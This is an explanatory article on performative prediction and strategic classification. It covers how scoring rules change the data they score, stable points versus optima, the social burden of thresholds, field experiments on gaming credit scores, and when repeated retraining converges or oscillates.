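# Performative Prediction and Strategic Classification as Models of Metric Updates Racing Gaming

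## What are strategic classification and performative prediction?

Strategic classification and performative prediction are closely related branches of machine-learning theory that study predictions that change what they predict. Strategic classification studies people who alter their data to get a better result from a classifier, a program that sorts cases into groups such as "lend" and "refuse". Performative prediction is broader and covers every case in which releasing a predictive model changes the data it is later applied to, whether or not anyone intended the change. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes sentences that do something instead of reporting something. For example, saying "I apologize" is itself an apology.

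### A lender and its applicants

A bank that wants to automate its lending fits a model to records of past borrowers that show their income, their open credit lines, the share of their credit limit in use (their "utilization"), and whether they repaid. It then refuses applicants with a high predicted risk or charges them more. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes two ways that using the model changes the data. A high predicted risk leads to a high interest rate, which itself makes default more likely. Applicants also learn which features the model rewards and change theirs to match. Somebody who has used 80% of the limit on one card can open a second card with the same limit, leave it unused, and cut their utilization to 40% without reducing their debt. Once enough applicants do this, low utilization is no longer a good predictor of repayment.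 The bank then refits its model, and applicants work out what the new one rewards.

Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, give an example from schooling. The number of books in a pupil's home correlates strongly with the pupil's success, so it could be useful in an admissions model. But once parents learn that it counts, they can fill an attic with unread books, and the number becomes a worse predictor.

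In all such cases, an *institution*, such as a bank, a platform or a laboratory that grades a model, sets and updates the score. The *agents* are the people, firms or AI systems it scores. The *scoring rule* is the model or metric the institution deploys, and θ (theta) stands for its adjustable numbers, such as the weights a credit model puts on income and utilization. *Gaming* means changing what the scoring rule measures without changing the quality it stands for, as the spare card does, while *improvement* means changing the quality itself, as paying off debt may do.

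Much of the theory models only gaming, in which agents change their features without changing the true outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded the wider field, makes this assumption in its simulation of a lender. Agents can change three of the ten features in the credit data (utilization, the number of open credit lines and the number of real estate loans), but these changes don't affect whether they default. The assumption makes the mathematics easier. However, *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) describes cases where changing a feature does affect the true outcome, and a model of pure gaming misdescribes how the data move in those cases.

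### Risk when the data respond

Ordinary machine learning starts with a collection of examples, each a pair z = (x, y) of features x and an outcome y. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the rule θ does on one example, such as by the squared gap between forecast and outcome. The *risk* of θ is its average loss over the distribution D that the examples come from, and training searches for the θ with the lowest risk. This assumes that D stays fixed. The assumption is safe in astronomy, where forecasting an eclipse does not change when it happens.

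Perdomo and colleagues drop the supposition. In place of a fixed D they put a *response map* D(θ), the distribution of data that results once agents have reacted to the scoring rule θ. The quantity that matters to the institution is then the *performative risk*, the expected loss of a rule on the data that the rule itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ).

The rule θ enters twice, once because it makes the forecasts and once because it shapes the data. That is the whole difficulty, and two different notions of a good rule come out of it. The *performative optimum* is the rule with the lowest performative risk:

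θ_PO = the θ that minimizes E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ).

The *stable point* is a rule that is the best available for the data it has brought about:

θ_PS = the θ that minimizes E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ_PS).

The formula for the stable point holds the distribution fixed while optimizing θ. An institution does the same when it collects data under the current rule and refits, a procedure known as *retraining*. Each release of a refitted rule is a new *deployment*, and agents react to it again. A stable point is a rule that retraining leaves unchanged.

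An institution can check whether a rule is stable by refitting it on the data it already has and seeing whether the rule changes. It can't check whether the rule is optimal this way, because that depends on how agents would respond to rules it has never deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title as the founding paper, compare stable points to echo chambers. A stable rule is always the best fit to the data it brings about, though some other rule may do much better once deployed.

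The response map also does not depend on history. In the model, deploying θ produces the same D(θ) today or in three years, whatever other rules came before. This keeps the theory simple, but it is a strong assumption, because a spammer who has learned a trick still knows it when an old filter comes back.

### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the two notions with a coin whose bias depends on a visible feature and on the forecast itself. The feature X is either +1 or −1. The institution forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and its loss is the squared error. The coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the strength of the feature's own effect on the bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's effect.

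If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the coin lands heads 70% of the time when X = 1 before any forecast is made, so the best rule for that data is θ = μ = 0.2, a forecast of 70%. When the institution deploys this rule, the frequency of heads rises to 74% (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2). Retraining on the new data gives θ = 0.24, which raises the frequency to 74.8%, and the next round gives θ = 0.248. With further rounds, θ converges to 0.25, where the forecast is 75%, the coin lands heads 75% of the time, and retraining changes nothing. In general, the stable point is θ = μ/(1 − ε), the solution to θ = μ + εθ.

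The optimum lies further out, at μ/(1 − 2ε).

| Scoring rule | Formula | θ | Forecast of heads, X = 1 | Actual frequency | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static answer | μ | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable point | μ/(1 − ε) | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Performative optimum | μ/(1 − 2ε) | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 |

The optimal rule has a lower loss than the stable rule, even though its forecast of the coin it produces is off by nearly seven points and the stable rule's forecast is exactly right. If we call μ + εθ the coin's lean, the performative risk is the sum of 1/4 − (lean)², which measures how unpredictable the coin is, and (lean − θ)², which measures how far the forecast misses. Retraining targets only the second term, because it treats the data as given, and it stops when that term is zero. An institution that knows how the coin responds to its forecast can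 do better by exaggerating the lean a little. This makes the forecast less accurate, but it also makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two routes to a low loss *learning*, which is fitting the data as they are, and *steering*, which is pushing the data towards a distribution that is easier to fit. In the coin example, moving from the stable point to the optimum raises the loss by about 0.007 on the existing data, but the resulting shift in the data lowers it by about 0.011.

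In this coin example, a higher forecast raises the probability of the outcome. Gaming usually has the opposite effect, because the more weight a rule puts on a feature, the less informative the feature becomes. A negative ε mimics this, and the same formulas apply. With μ = 0.2 and ε = −0.2, the stable point is 0.167 and the optimum is 0.143, both below the static value of 0.2. The institution that anticipates the reaction therefore puts less weight on the feature than the one that only refits.

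### Where the two fields come from

Economists encountered the problem long before computer scientists did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was hopeless because any forecast published with authority would alter the course of the economy. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and independently Herbert Simon, gave a partial answer. If the outcome is a number between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on the published forecast, at least one forecast will come true after publication. On a square graph with forecasts along the bottom and outcomes up the side, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. The idea of a stable point descends from this argument.

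Machine learning researchers came to the subject through spam. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described how spammers beat the early filters by adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation, and how they found new tricks once the filters caught up. They modeled this as a game in which every change to a message reduces the spammer's gain, and the spammer gives up when the disguise would lose more than it earns. They also noted that existing methods for data that drift over time were inadequate because those methods did not let the data change as a function of the classifier.

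Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, model a game in which an email provider commits to a filter and a spammer inspects it before responding. Game theorists call the party that commits first the *leader* and the one that responds the *follower*. The leader's best choice, given the follower's response, is the *Stackelberg equilibrium*. The two sides' goals need not be exact opposites, since the spammer wants profit while the provider wants to catch spam without blocking honest mail. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, have both sides move at once. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices in which neither side gains by changing only its own. Brückner and Scheffer warn that a provider who relies on this equilibrium has no guarantee once the spammer can probe the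 filter before writing the next message.

Hardt and colleagues extended the game from spammers to students, borrowers and job applicants, and gave the field its name. Their players are Jury, who publishes a classifier, and Contestant, who knows the classifier and may change his input at a cost. Jury wants the result to match the true label of the original input. They argue against treating the game as zero-sum, because both sides gain when a good college admits a good student. They also had a practical motive. Institutions often keep scoring rules secret for fear of gaming, but the rules can leak, outsiders can infer them from decisions, and regulation sometimes requires disclosure.

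In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues assumed a response map but nothing about the motives behind it, so their framework contains the older ones. They recover strategic classification by specifying how to draw one example from D(θ). A person (x, y) is drawn from the population as it was before any deployment and replaces x with the best response, meaning the change that gives the highest gain minus cost under θ. The example consists of the changed features and the old y. With this D(θ), the Stackelberg equilibrium and the performative optimum are the same by definition. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) matches the stable point to the Nash equilibrium, since the institution there picks the best rule for the current data and does not try to move them. The old disagreement over whether the filter's owner moves first or both sides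 move together therefore corresponds to the difference between the performative optimum and the stable point.

Not all performative prediction is strategic classification. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, drivers who all follow a navigation system onto the fastest route and jam it have not manipulated anything. Neither has a borrower who defaults because of a high interest rate.

Strategic classification is by definition a special case of performative prediction, but the theorems about performative prediction do not automatically apply to it. The guarantees for retraining require the data distribution D(θ) to shift gradually as θ shifts. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, by Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, shows that perfectly informed, perfectly rational agents make the aggregate response jump, and notes that such jumps are often absent from real data.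 The guarantees may therefore not cover the standard model of strategic classification, which assumes such agents.

### Three separate questions

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when agents react weakly enough relative to the shape of the loss function, and they construct cases beyond that limit in which it swings back and forth forever.

The same paper shows that, under certain conditions on the loss, stable points and performative optima lie close together, but the bound on the distance between them grows as agents become more responsive. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic give a version of the coin with no natural lean (μ = 0), in which the stable point maximizes the performative risk for any ε between 0.5 and 1. When ε is 0.8, for example, retraining converges to θ = 0, a forecast of 50% for a coin that does land heads half the time, with a loss of 0.25. Had the institution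 deployed θ = 0.5, it would have forecast heads with certainty whenever X = 1, heads would have come up 90% of the time in those cases, and the loss would have been 0.10.

A metric can stop changing after it has lost much of its usefulness. In the coin example with ε = −0.2, always forecasting 50% gives a loss of 0.25, and using the feature originally reduced that by 0.04. At the stable point the reduction is only 0.028, so the feature has lost about three tenths of its value, and even the performative optimum recovers almost none of what was lost. A low loss by itself is also weak evidence that a metric is informative, because a rule can achieve one by steering outcomes. For example, a bank whose interest rates drove every borrower into default would forecast default perfectly.

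## How do those being scored respond, and how quickly?

In strategic classification, the response map D(θ) follows from agents' costs of changing their features. These costs determine how strongly agents react to a rule and how good a rule the institution can find.

### The game

In the game that Hardt and colleagues defined, every member x of a population has a true label h(x), either +1 or −1, and a cost function c(x, y) gives the price of moving from features x to features y. The institution publishes a classifier f, which also returns +1 or −1. The agent sees f and chooses the y with the highest value of

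f(y) − c(x, y).

The institution succeeds when f(y) = h(x). Passing instead of failing raises f from −1 to +1, a gain of 2. An agent who already passes therefore keeps the same features. Any other agent switches to the passing features with the lowest cost of change, if that cost is below 2.

How hard it is for the institution to find its best rule depends on the cost function. The easy case is what Hardt and colleagues call a *separable* cost. In its simplest form, every set of features y has a price g(y), moving to a more expensive set costs the difference, and moving to a cheaper one is free:

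c(x, y) = max(0, g(y) − g(x)).

Books in the home fit this pattern. A family with 50 books that wants 100 has to pay for 50 more, but it can throw books away for free.

Under a separable cost, the institution needs only a threshold on g. If it publishes a more complicated rule, agents who want to pass all aim for the feature set with the lowest g among those the rule accepts. Agents who can reach that set pass and everyone else fails, so a threshold at that value of g passes exactly the same agents. The institution can therefore take a sample of labeled cases, try each threshold that sorts the sample differently, and keep the one with the fewest errors. Hardt and colleagues prove that this comes close to the best possible result, even when the true classifier is too complex for a fast algorithm to learn.

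Separability is a strong assumption, though. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that it makes moving between any two sets of features free in at least one direction. For example, if one applicant has a high income and no credit history, and another has a low income and a long history, a separable cost would let at least one of them acquire the other's features for free.

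For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a near-optimal rule is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time once the population is large. This holds even if the institution knows everybody's true label and the cost behaves like an ordinary distance, equal in both directions. In the population they construct for the proof, every move costs either 1.5 or 2.5 and passing gains an agent 2, so each agent will move to some neighboring points and not others. Choosing which points to pass then becomes as hard as deciding whether a long list of either-or conditions can all hold at once. An intermediate case is a cost that is the minimum of several separable costs, as when an agent can choose the lowest-cost of a few routes to a pass. The running time of their algorithm for this case grows exponentially with the number of routes.

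An institution will seldom know the true costs of gaming, so it matters how much a rough guess hurts its classifier. Hardt and colleagues tested this on 7,076 reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site that recommends places. They gave each of 15 features a crude cost. Removing a link or a phone number had a high cost, because the spammer loses business, and adding words had almost none. They then simulated spammers whose real costs differed from the assumed ones. Their classifier still beat a standard one that ignored gaming, even when the spammers gamed only a little. Because the gaming was simulated, the test measures tolerance for wrong costs but doesn't show whether spammers respond the way the model assumes.

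### A threshold that has to rise from 6 to 8

A small example shows what the institution's best rule looks like and what it does to the agents. Take a score from 0 to 10, with applicants spread evenly along it. Those at 6 or above are qualified. Passing is worth 1, each point of gaming costs 0.5, and an applicant who would exactly break even goes ahead. (The gain is 1 here and not 2 because a fail counts as 0 instead of −1.)

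Applicants will add up to 2 points to their scores if that lets them pass. If the institution sets the threshold at 6, which would be correct without gaming, applicants between 4 and 6 raise their scores to 6 and pass. They make up 20% of all applicants, and none of them is qualified. If the institution raises the threshold to 8, applicants at 6 can just reach it and those below 6 can't. Exactly the qualified applicants then pass, although those between 6 and 8 still have to game their scores.

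Moving the threshold from 6 to 8 changes who does the gaming but not the total spending. At 6, unqualified applicants between 4 and 6 spend an average of 0.5 each to get a pass they don't deserve. At 8, all the spending is by qualified applicants between 6 and 8, who spend an average of 0.5 each to get a pass they would have received without spending anything if nobody gamed.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, made this cost part of the analysis. They define the *social burden* of a rule as the average price that a qualified person would have to pay to pass. In the example it looks like this:

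| Threshold | Who passes | Wrong decisions | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 and above | 20% | 0 |
| 7 | 5 and above | 10% | 0.06 |
| 8 | 6 and above | 0% | 0.25 |
| 9 | 7 and above | 10% | 0.56 |

Accuracy peaks at 8 while the burden keeps rising. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that any rule more accurate than the ordinary no-gaming threshold also puts a higher burden on the qualified, provided that features signaling a better outcome are always harder to reach and that getting worse takes no effort. The Stackelberg equilibrium, which most of the earlier work recommends, has the highest accuracy and the highest burden of any threshold worth considering. Milli and colleagues argue that an institution should often choose a threshold between the no-gaming one and the equilibrium. For example, a relief agency that allocates aid after a disaster can't let everyone game its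 rule, but the people who need aid most may find it very hard to prove their need.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) measures the burden on qualified people by what they actually spend, whereas Milli and colleagues measure it by what those people would need to spend. Raising the threshold from 8 to 9 leaves actual spending per qualified applicant at 0.25, because applicants between 6 and 7 give up, but it more than doubles the needed spending. Only the second measure therefore reflects the burden on applicants who give up because the threshold is too high.

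The burden is also uneven when groups need different amounts of effort to raise their scores. If one group needs twice as much effort as another for every point, and the groups are otherwise identical, its burden is twice as high and the gap widens each time the threshold rises. Milli and colleagues looked for a related effect in 301,536 American credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so a higher threshold increased the difference in burden between the two groups. The scores and repayments are real data, but Milli and colleagues assumed how much effort it takes to raise a score by one point.

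### When gaming becomes cheap

The threshold in the example has to exceed 6 by the number of points an applicant can profitably add, which is 1 divided by the cost per point. That puts it at 8 when the cost is 0.5 and at 10, the top of the scale, when the cost is 0.25. If the cost falls to 0.1, an applicant at 0 can profitably climb to 10. The threshold then passes everybody unless it is set above 10, where nobody can reach it.

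The score becomes useless well before that. At a cost of 0.125, the strictest possible threshold, 10, passes everyone from 2 upwards and gets 40% of applicants wrong, the same error rate as rejecting everyone without looking at their scores.

With a longer scale, this institution could set a threshold of 14 and again separate the qualified from the rest, but only because gaming costs every applicant the same. Suppose instead that it costs 0.5 per point for half of the applicants and 0.25 for the other half, who are better at it. A threshold of 8 then lets in skilled gamers from 4 upwards, and a threshold of 10 shuts out qualified but unskilled applicants between 6 and 8. Every threshold from 8 to 10 gets 10% of applicants wrong, and no other threshold does better. Gaming reduces accuracy mostly when agents differ in how well they game, because the score then reflects both quality and skill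 at gaming.

Gaming can also make predictions more accurate when qualified people find it easier than others do, because the effort then becomes evidence of quality. Economists' models of education work similarly, with people getting a degree to signal ability they already have. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) simulates a case in which gaming improves predictions, even those of a rule that doesn't account for it.

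### From the price of gaming to sensitivity

A threshold makes agents respond fully or not at all. Many scores work more smoothly, as when an interest rate rises with predicted risk. Let the score be θx, where θ is the weight on a feature x, and suppose the agent wants a low score. Changing the feature from x to y costs (y − x)²/(2ε), so small changes are cheap and large ones are disproportionately expensive. The agent then picks the y that minimizes

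θy + (y − x)²/(2ε).

Setting the derivative to zero gives θ + (y − x)/ε = 0, and so

y = x − εθ.

Every agent shifts its feature by the same amount, εθ, so when the institution changes its weight θ by one unit, all the data move by ε. Here ε is the *sensitivity* of the response map, the most that the data distribution can move per unit of change in the scoring rule. It determines whether retraining converges.

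Since ε is in the denominator of the cost, halving the cost of a given change doubles the sensitivity. Raising the weight from 1 to 2 lowers every feature by another 0.5 when ε = 0.5, and by another 2 when ε = 2. Each agent's total cost is εθ²/2, which rises as gaming gets easier because agents do so much more of it.

By the same algebra, an agent who games the score by shifting its feature by εθ lowers the score by εθ². With several equally costly features, the score falls by ε times the sum of the squared weights. That sum is also the penalty in ridge regression, which keeps weights small so that a model doesn't fit the noise in its data. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, derive this link for models fitted to clean data and then applied to people who game them, and find that with quadratic costs the bias is proportional to the ridge penalty. Keeping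 weights small therefore limits both gaming and overfitting, but the two purposes can call for different amounts of shrinking.

### Why exact best responses jump

The linear response changes gradually as the rule changes, but the best response to a hard threshold does not. In the example with a threshold of 8, everyone between 6 and 8 moves to exactly 8, so 40% of applicants score 8 or more and nobody scores between 6 and 8. If the institution lowers the threshold to 7.99, the same applicants stop at 7.99, and only 20% score 8 or more. The average score barely moves, but anything that depends on who is above a fixed line, such as an error rate, jumps.

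Individual behavior in the model is just as abrupt. An applicant at 5.9 does nothing, while one at 6 climbs two points, even though the effort cancels out the entire benefit of passing. For this to happen, applicants would have to know the threshold exactly, control their scores exactly, and be willing to game for no net gain. Real applicants guess at the threshold. Some overshoot to be safe, others fall short, and others never try.

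In Jagadeesan and colleagues' *noisy response* model, each agent aims for its best response but misses by a random amount. The errors smooth out the pile-up at the threshold, so the data as a whole respond gradually to changes in the rule. For the same limit on agents' effort, the best threshold is lower than the one for perfect gamers, and it approaches that threshold only as the errors shrink to zero. In the example, an institution facing imperfect gamers should therefore set its threshold below 8. An institution can estimate the noise and the effort that gaming takes by studying individuals, without deploying one rule after another to find out how people react.

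### Gaming or improving

The analysis so far treats the agent's true quality as fixed. Often an agent could also raise its score by improving, and whether it does depends first on how much effort improving takes compared with gaming. If the same increase in score takes 0.5 units of effort by gaming and 0.8 by real improvement, an agent who faces a single test will game.

An institution that measures several things has more control over how people respond. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask which kinds of effort a scoring rule can induce when agents divide their effort among several activities. Suppose a course has an exam and homework. An hour of study adds 2 points to the exam and 1 to the homework, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework and nothing to the exam. Studying raises the grade more if the exam has more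 weight than the homework, and copying does if the homework has more. Now suppose that pupils can copy in the exam too, so that an hour of copying adds 2 points there as well as 3 to the homework. Copying then raises the grade at least as much as studying, whatever the weights are. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that this is the general obstacle. If agents can improve their measured features by shifting effort from the activity the institution wants to one it doesn't want, no scoring rule can induce the activity it wants.

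Their agents always push for a higher score and understand how effort turns into features. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes both assumptions. Its agents want only a reasonably high chance of passing, and they may not fully understand the rule or the causes behind it.

Repeated testing can also change whether agents game or improve, because improvement lasts and gaming has to be repeated. Suppose an agent must hold one extra point through a series of tests and keeps 90% of any real improvement from one test to the next. Gaming takes 0.5 units of effort every time. Improvement takes 0.8 at first and then 0.08 per test to replace what fades. After two tests the gamer has used 1.00 and the improver 0.88, and the difference keeps growing. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026)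 models this with agents who climb a ladder of levels with rising rewards, where a test at each level promotes them, demotes them or leaves them in place. If the thresholds rise in small enough steps, an agent who never games does better in the long run than one who never improves, even though gaming takes less effort per point. The result requires agents to look ahead, since one who cares only about the next test will always game. It also depends on the thresholds, because under others completely unqualified gamers reach very high levels.

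All of these schemes require the institution to know which features cause the quality it cares about. A lender may find that people with low utilization repay more often, either because paying down a balance makes repayment easier or because careful people tend to have low balances and would repay anyway. Rewarding low utilization encourages improvement in the first case and pointless rearranging of debt in the second, but the lender's records show the same correlation in both. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, prove that any procedure for designing classifiers that encourage improvement must solve a non-trivial causal inference problem. Refitting the rule to past data, however often, does not solve that problem.

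### What people do in practice

The theory usually assumes that agents respond at once. Milli and colleagues doubt this, because people don't know a new classifier perfectly and get better at gaming it as they learn. They cite self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade advice on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Since it is hard to predict how such knowledge will spread, they suggest that an institution gradually move its threshold from the no-gaming level to the Stackelberg level, which in the example would mean from 6 to 8.

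Governments that use scores to decide who gets welfare have seen gaming on a large scale. Björkegren and colleagues summarize a study of Colombia by Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover (2011), which found that manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget after local officials learned the eligibility rule for social programs. There were also anecdotes of families hiding assets and borrowing and lending children. In an Indonesian experiment that Björkegren and colleagues also cite, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey. Both cases involve changing what is recorded about a household, which is about the easiest way to game a score.

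Björkegren and colleagues measured the cost of gaming directly in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Their app imitated those Kenyan lenders use to turn phone habits into credit scores. Participants could keep it for about 16 weeks, and each Wednesday it offered them a new challenge with a cash reward. In some weeks the challenge paid nothing for changing behavior, which gave the researchers a baseline. In others it rewarded a single habit, such as sending texts, and the researchers used the size of the response to estimate the cost of changing that habit.

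Responses varied widely by behavior. One extra US cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while one cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by 0.5. Assuming quadratic costs, as in the derivation above, the researchers estimated that outgoing texts were about 17 times as easy to change as outgoing calls, and therefore 17 times as sensitive to incentives. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming 2.5 times as easy as those at the 10th, a wider spread than the one that undermined every threshold in the example with mixed costs.

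The last stage rewarded participants for getting a particular result from the app. One challenge offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, a little under $10 at the time, if the app guessed that they were high earners. Some participants faced an ordinary rule fitted to the baseline data, and others faced one that the researchers had adjusted for the measured costs. The adjusted rule cut the reward for sending fewer texts from about 0.40 to 0.11 cents per text and left the weight on calls nearly unchanged. Some participants learned only the goal, while others also saw the weights and got a calculator that showed what each change would earn. The table gives the typical error in dollars, pooled over challenges about income, intelligence and phone activity, for payouts that averaged about $3:

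| Rule | Weights hidden | Weights disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.00 | 4.93 |
| Adjusted for gaming | 3.80 | 4.31 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%, while the disclosed adjusted rule did only 8% worse than the hidden ordinary one. This is good evidence that anticipating gaming helps, but the samples were small, at 216 to 252 person-weeks per disclosed rule. Phone habits explained only about 2% of the variation in income and in intelligence scores, so gaming could not reduce accuracy much for those two traits. These figures come from the April 2020 version of the paper and may differ in the later versions, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) and *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

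The individual reactions fit noisy response better than exact best response. When asked to act like high earners, participants who didn't know the weights often changed their behavior in the wrong direction, making fewer calls and sending more texts. Those who saw the weights changed in the right direction, making about 12 more calls and sending about 16 fewer texts in the week, but both estimates were too imprecise to rule out no change.

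An institution may be able to roughly estimate the costs of gaming without running an experiment like this one. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including academics, local research staff and American online workers, to predict how Kenyans would react to the rewards. The costs implied by their predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs, though the respondents underestimated them.

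Each challenge ran from Wednesday noon to Tuesday evening, so people who knew the rule reacted within about six days, which is faster than most institutions update anything. But the researchers had discussed ways of changing each habit with the participants beforehand, and they paid out every week. A borrower who faces a real lender first has to work out what the lender measures, which takes longer, but then has far more than six days to find easier tricks. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how long people take to understand a rule.

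An institution can speed up that learning by accident. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study by Andres Gonzalez-Lira and Ahmed Mobarak (2019) in which Chilean authorities stepped up enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish. The extra enforcement gave vendors more chances to learn how it worked, and they got better at evading it.

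## When does repeated retraining settle, and when does it oscillate?

An institution that keeps refitting its scoring rule to the newest data produces a sequence of rules, θ(0), θ(1), θ(2) and so on, in which each rule follows from the one before it:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimizes E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ(t)).

Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure *repeated risk minimization* and write G(θ) for the rule that a refit produces after the institution deploys θ. A stable point is then a rule with G(θ) = θ. The formula is idealized because it assumes that the institution has enough data to know D(θ(t)) exactly and that agents finish reacting before the next refit. Real agents may adapt more gradually.

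### One weight on one proxy

An invented example with a single number shows most of what can happen. Suppose an institution scores people partly on a proxy, such as low credit utilization, and has to choose the proxy's weight θ. The right weight is whatever the proxy is currently worth as evidence of quality, which the institution can measure from its data. Without gaming, the proxy is worth a. Once it carries weight, agents game it, and its measured value falls by k for every unit of weight, to a − kθ. An institution that retrains sets the next weight to the value it has just measured:

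θ(t+1) = a − kθ(t).

The weight stops changing when θ = a − kθ, so the stable point is a/(1 + k), where the weight matches the proxy's measured value. Subtracting the stable point from both sides of the formula shows that each refit multiplies the distance from it by −k. The minus sign means that every refit overshoots to the other side, and the size of k determines whether the overshoot shrinks.

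The table uses a = 1 and starts from a weight of 1, which is correct for data from before any gaming:

| Round | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0 | −1.625 |
| 4 | 0.688 | 1 | 3.438 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0 | −4.156 |
| 6 | 0.672 | 1 | 7.234 |
| Stable point | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With k = 0.5, the weight oscillates around the stable point and converges to it. With k = 1, it alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A weight of 1 leads agents to game the proxy until it is uninformative, so the institution drops it. Nobody then has a reason to game it, so it becomes informative again and the institution restores the full weight. Each refit is correct for the data it was fitted to, but the new weight then changes the data. Moving only part of the way to the new weight each time would damp the oscillation.

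With k = 1.5, the swings grow and the weight can turn negative, so the institution penalizes the proxy and agents lower it. Real institutions limit their weights. If this one keeps its weight between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5, close to the stable point of 0.4, the weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.625, 0.063, 0.906, 0, 1, 0, 1, and they continue to alternate between the two limits permanently.

With quadratic costs, halving the cost of gaming doubles the sensitivity. It also doubles k if the proxy loses value in proportion to how far agents move it. A metric with k = 0.75 settles under retraining, but halving the cost of gaming then raises k to 1.5, and the metric never settles on the same retraining schedule.

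### Sensitivity, smoothness and curvature

Perdomo and colleagues find a similar boundary for rules with many parameters and for almost any kind of data. Their condition combines three numbers.

The first is the sensitivity ε. Measuring how far the data move requires a distance between two distributions, and Perdomo and colleagues use the *earth mover's distance*. Imagine each distribution as a heap of earth. The distance is the least work it takes to reshape one heap into the other, counting the amount of earth times how far it travels. If everyone's utilization falls by 0.1, the data have moved by 0.1. If half of all people lower theirs by 0.2 and the rest do nothing, the data have also moved by 0.1. A response map has sensitivity ε if, for every pair of rules,

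distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′.

The smoothness β is the most that the slope of the loss with respect to θ can change per unit of change in a data point or in θ. Training aims for the θ where the slope of the average loss is zero. When β is small, a slight change in the data changes that slope only slightly.

The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss bends upwards. At every distance d from any rule, the loss lies at least γd²/2 above its tangent line at that rule. A loss with γ above zero is *strongly convex*. A loss shaped like a steep bowl has a large γ. In a shallow bowl, a slight tilt can move the lowest point a long way, so a small change in the data can produce a very different rule.

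The stability ratio is ρ = εβ/γ. In the weight example, the loss is (y − θ)², where y is the proxy's measured value. Its slope in θ, 2(θ − y), changes by 2 for each unit of θ or y, so β and γ are both 2. The measured value moves by k per unit of weight, so ε = k and therefore ρ = k.

### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable point and retraining converges to it from any starting rule. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most ρ, so after t rounds it is at most ρ^t times the original distance. This is called convergence at a *linear rate*. In the weight example, ρ = k and retraining cycles forever at k = 1, so the threshold of 1 is exact there.

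Settling can be slow near that boundary. In the weight example, cutting the distance by a factor of 100 takes 7 rounds when k = 0.5, 44 when k = 0.9 and 459 when k = 0.99. An institution that refits once a quarter would take 11 years to complete 44 rounds.

The proof compares what happens after the institution deploys two different rules, θ and θ′. With a single parameter it goes as follows:

1. The average loss on the data from θ has its minimum at G(θ). Since the loss has curvature of at least γ, its slope at any other point is at least γ times the distance to that minimum. At the point G(θ′), the slope is therefore at least γ × |G(θ) − G(θ′)|.
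2. The average loss on the data from θ′ has its minimum at G(θ′), so its slope there is zero.
3. The two average losses differ only in their data. The data are at most ε × |θ − θ′| apart, and each unit of that distance changes the slope by at most β. At G(θ′), the two slopes therefore differ by at most εβ × |θ − θ′|.
4. Putting these together gives γ × |G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ εβ × |θ − θ′|. Dividing by γ shows that the new rules are at most ρ times as far apart as the old ones.

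With many parameters or limits on θ, the proof uses inequalities in place of the zero slopes but reaches the same result.

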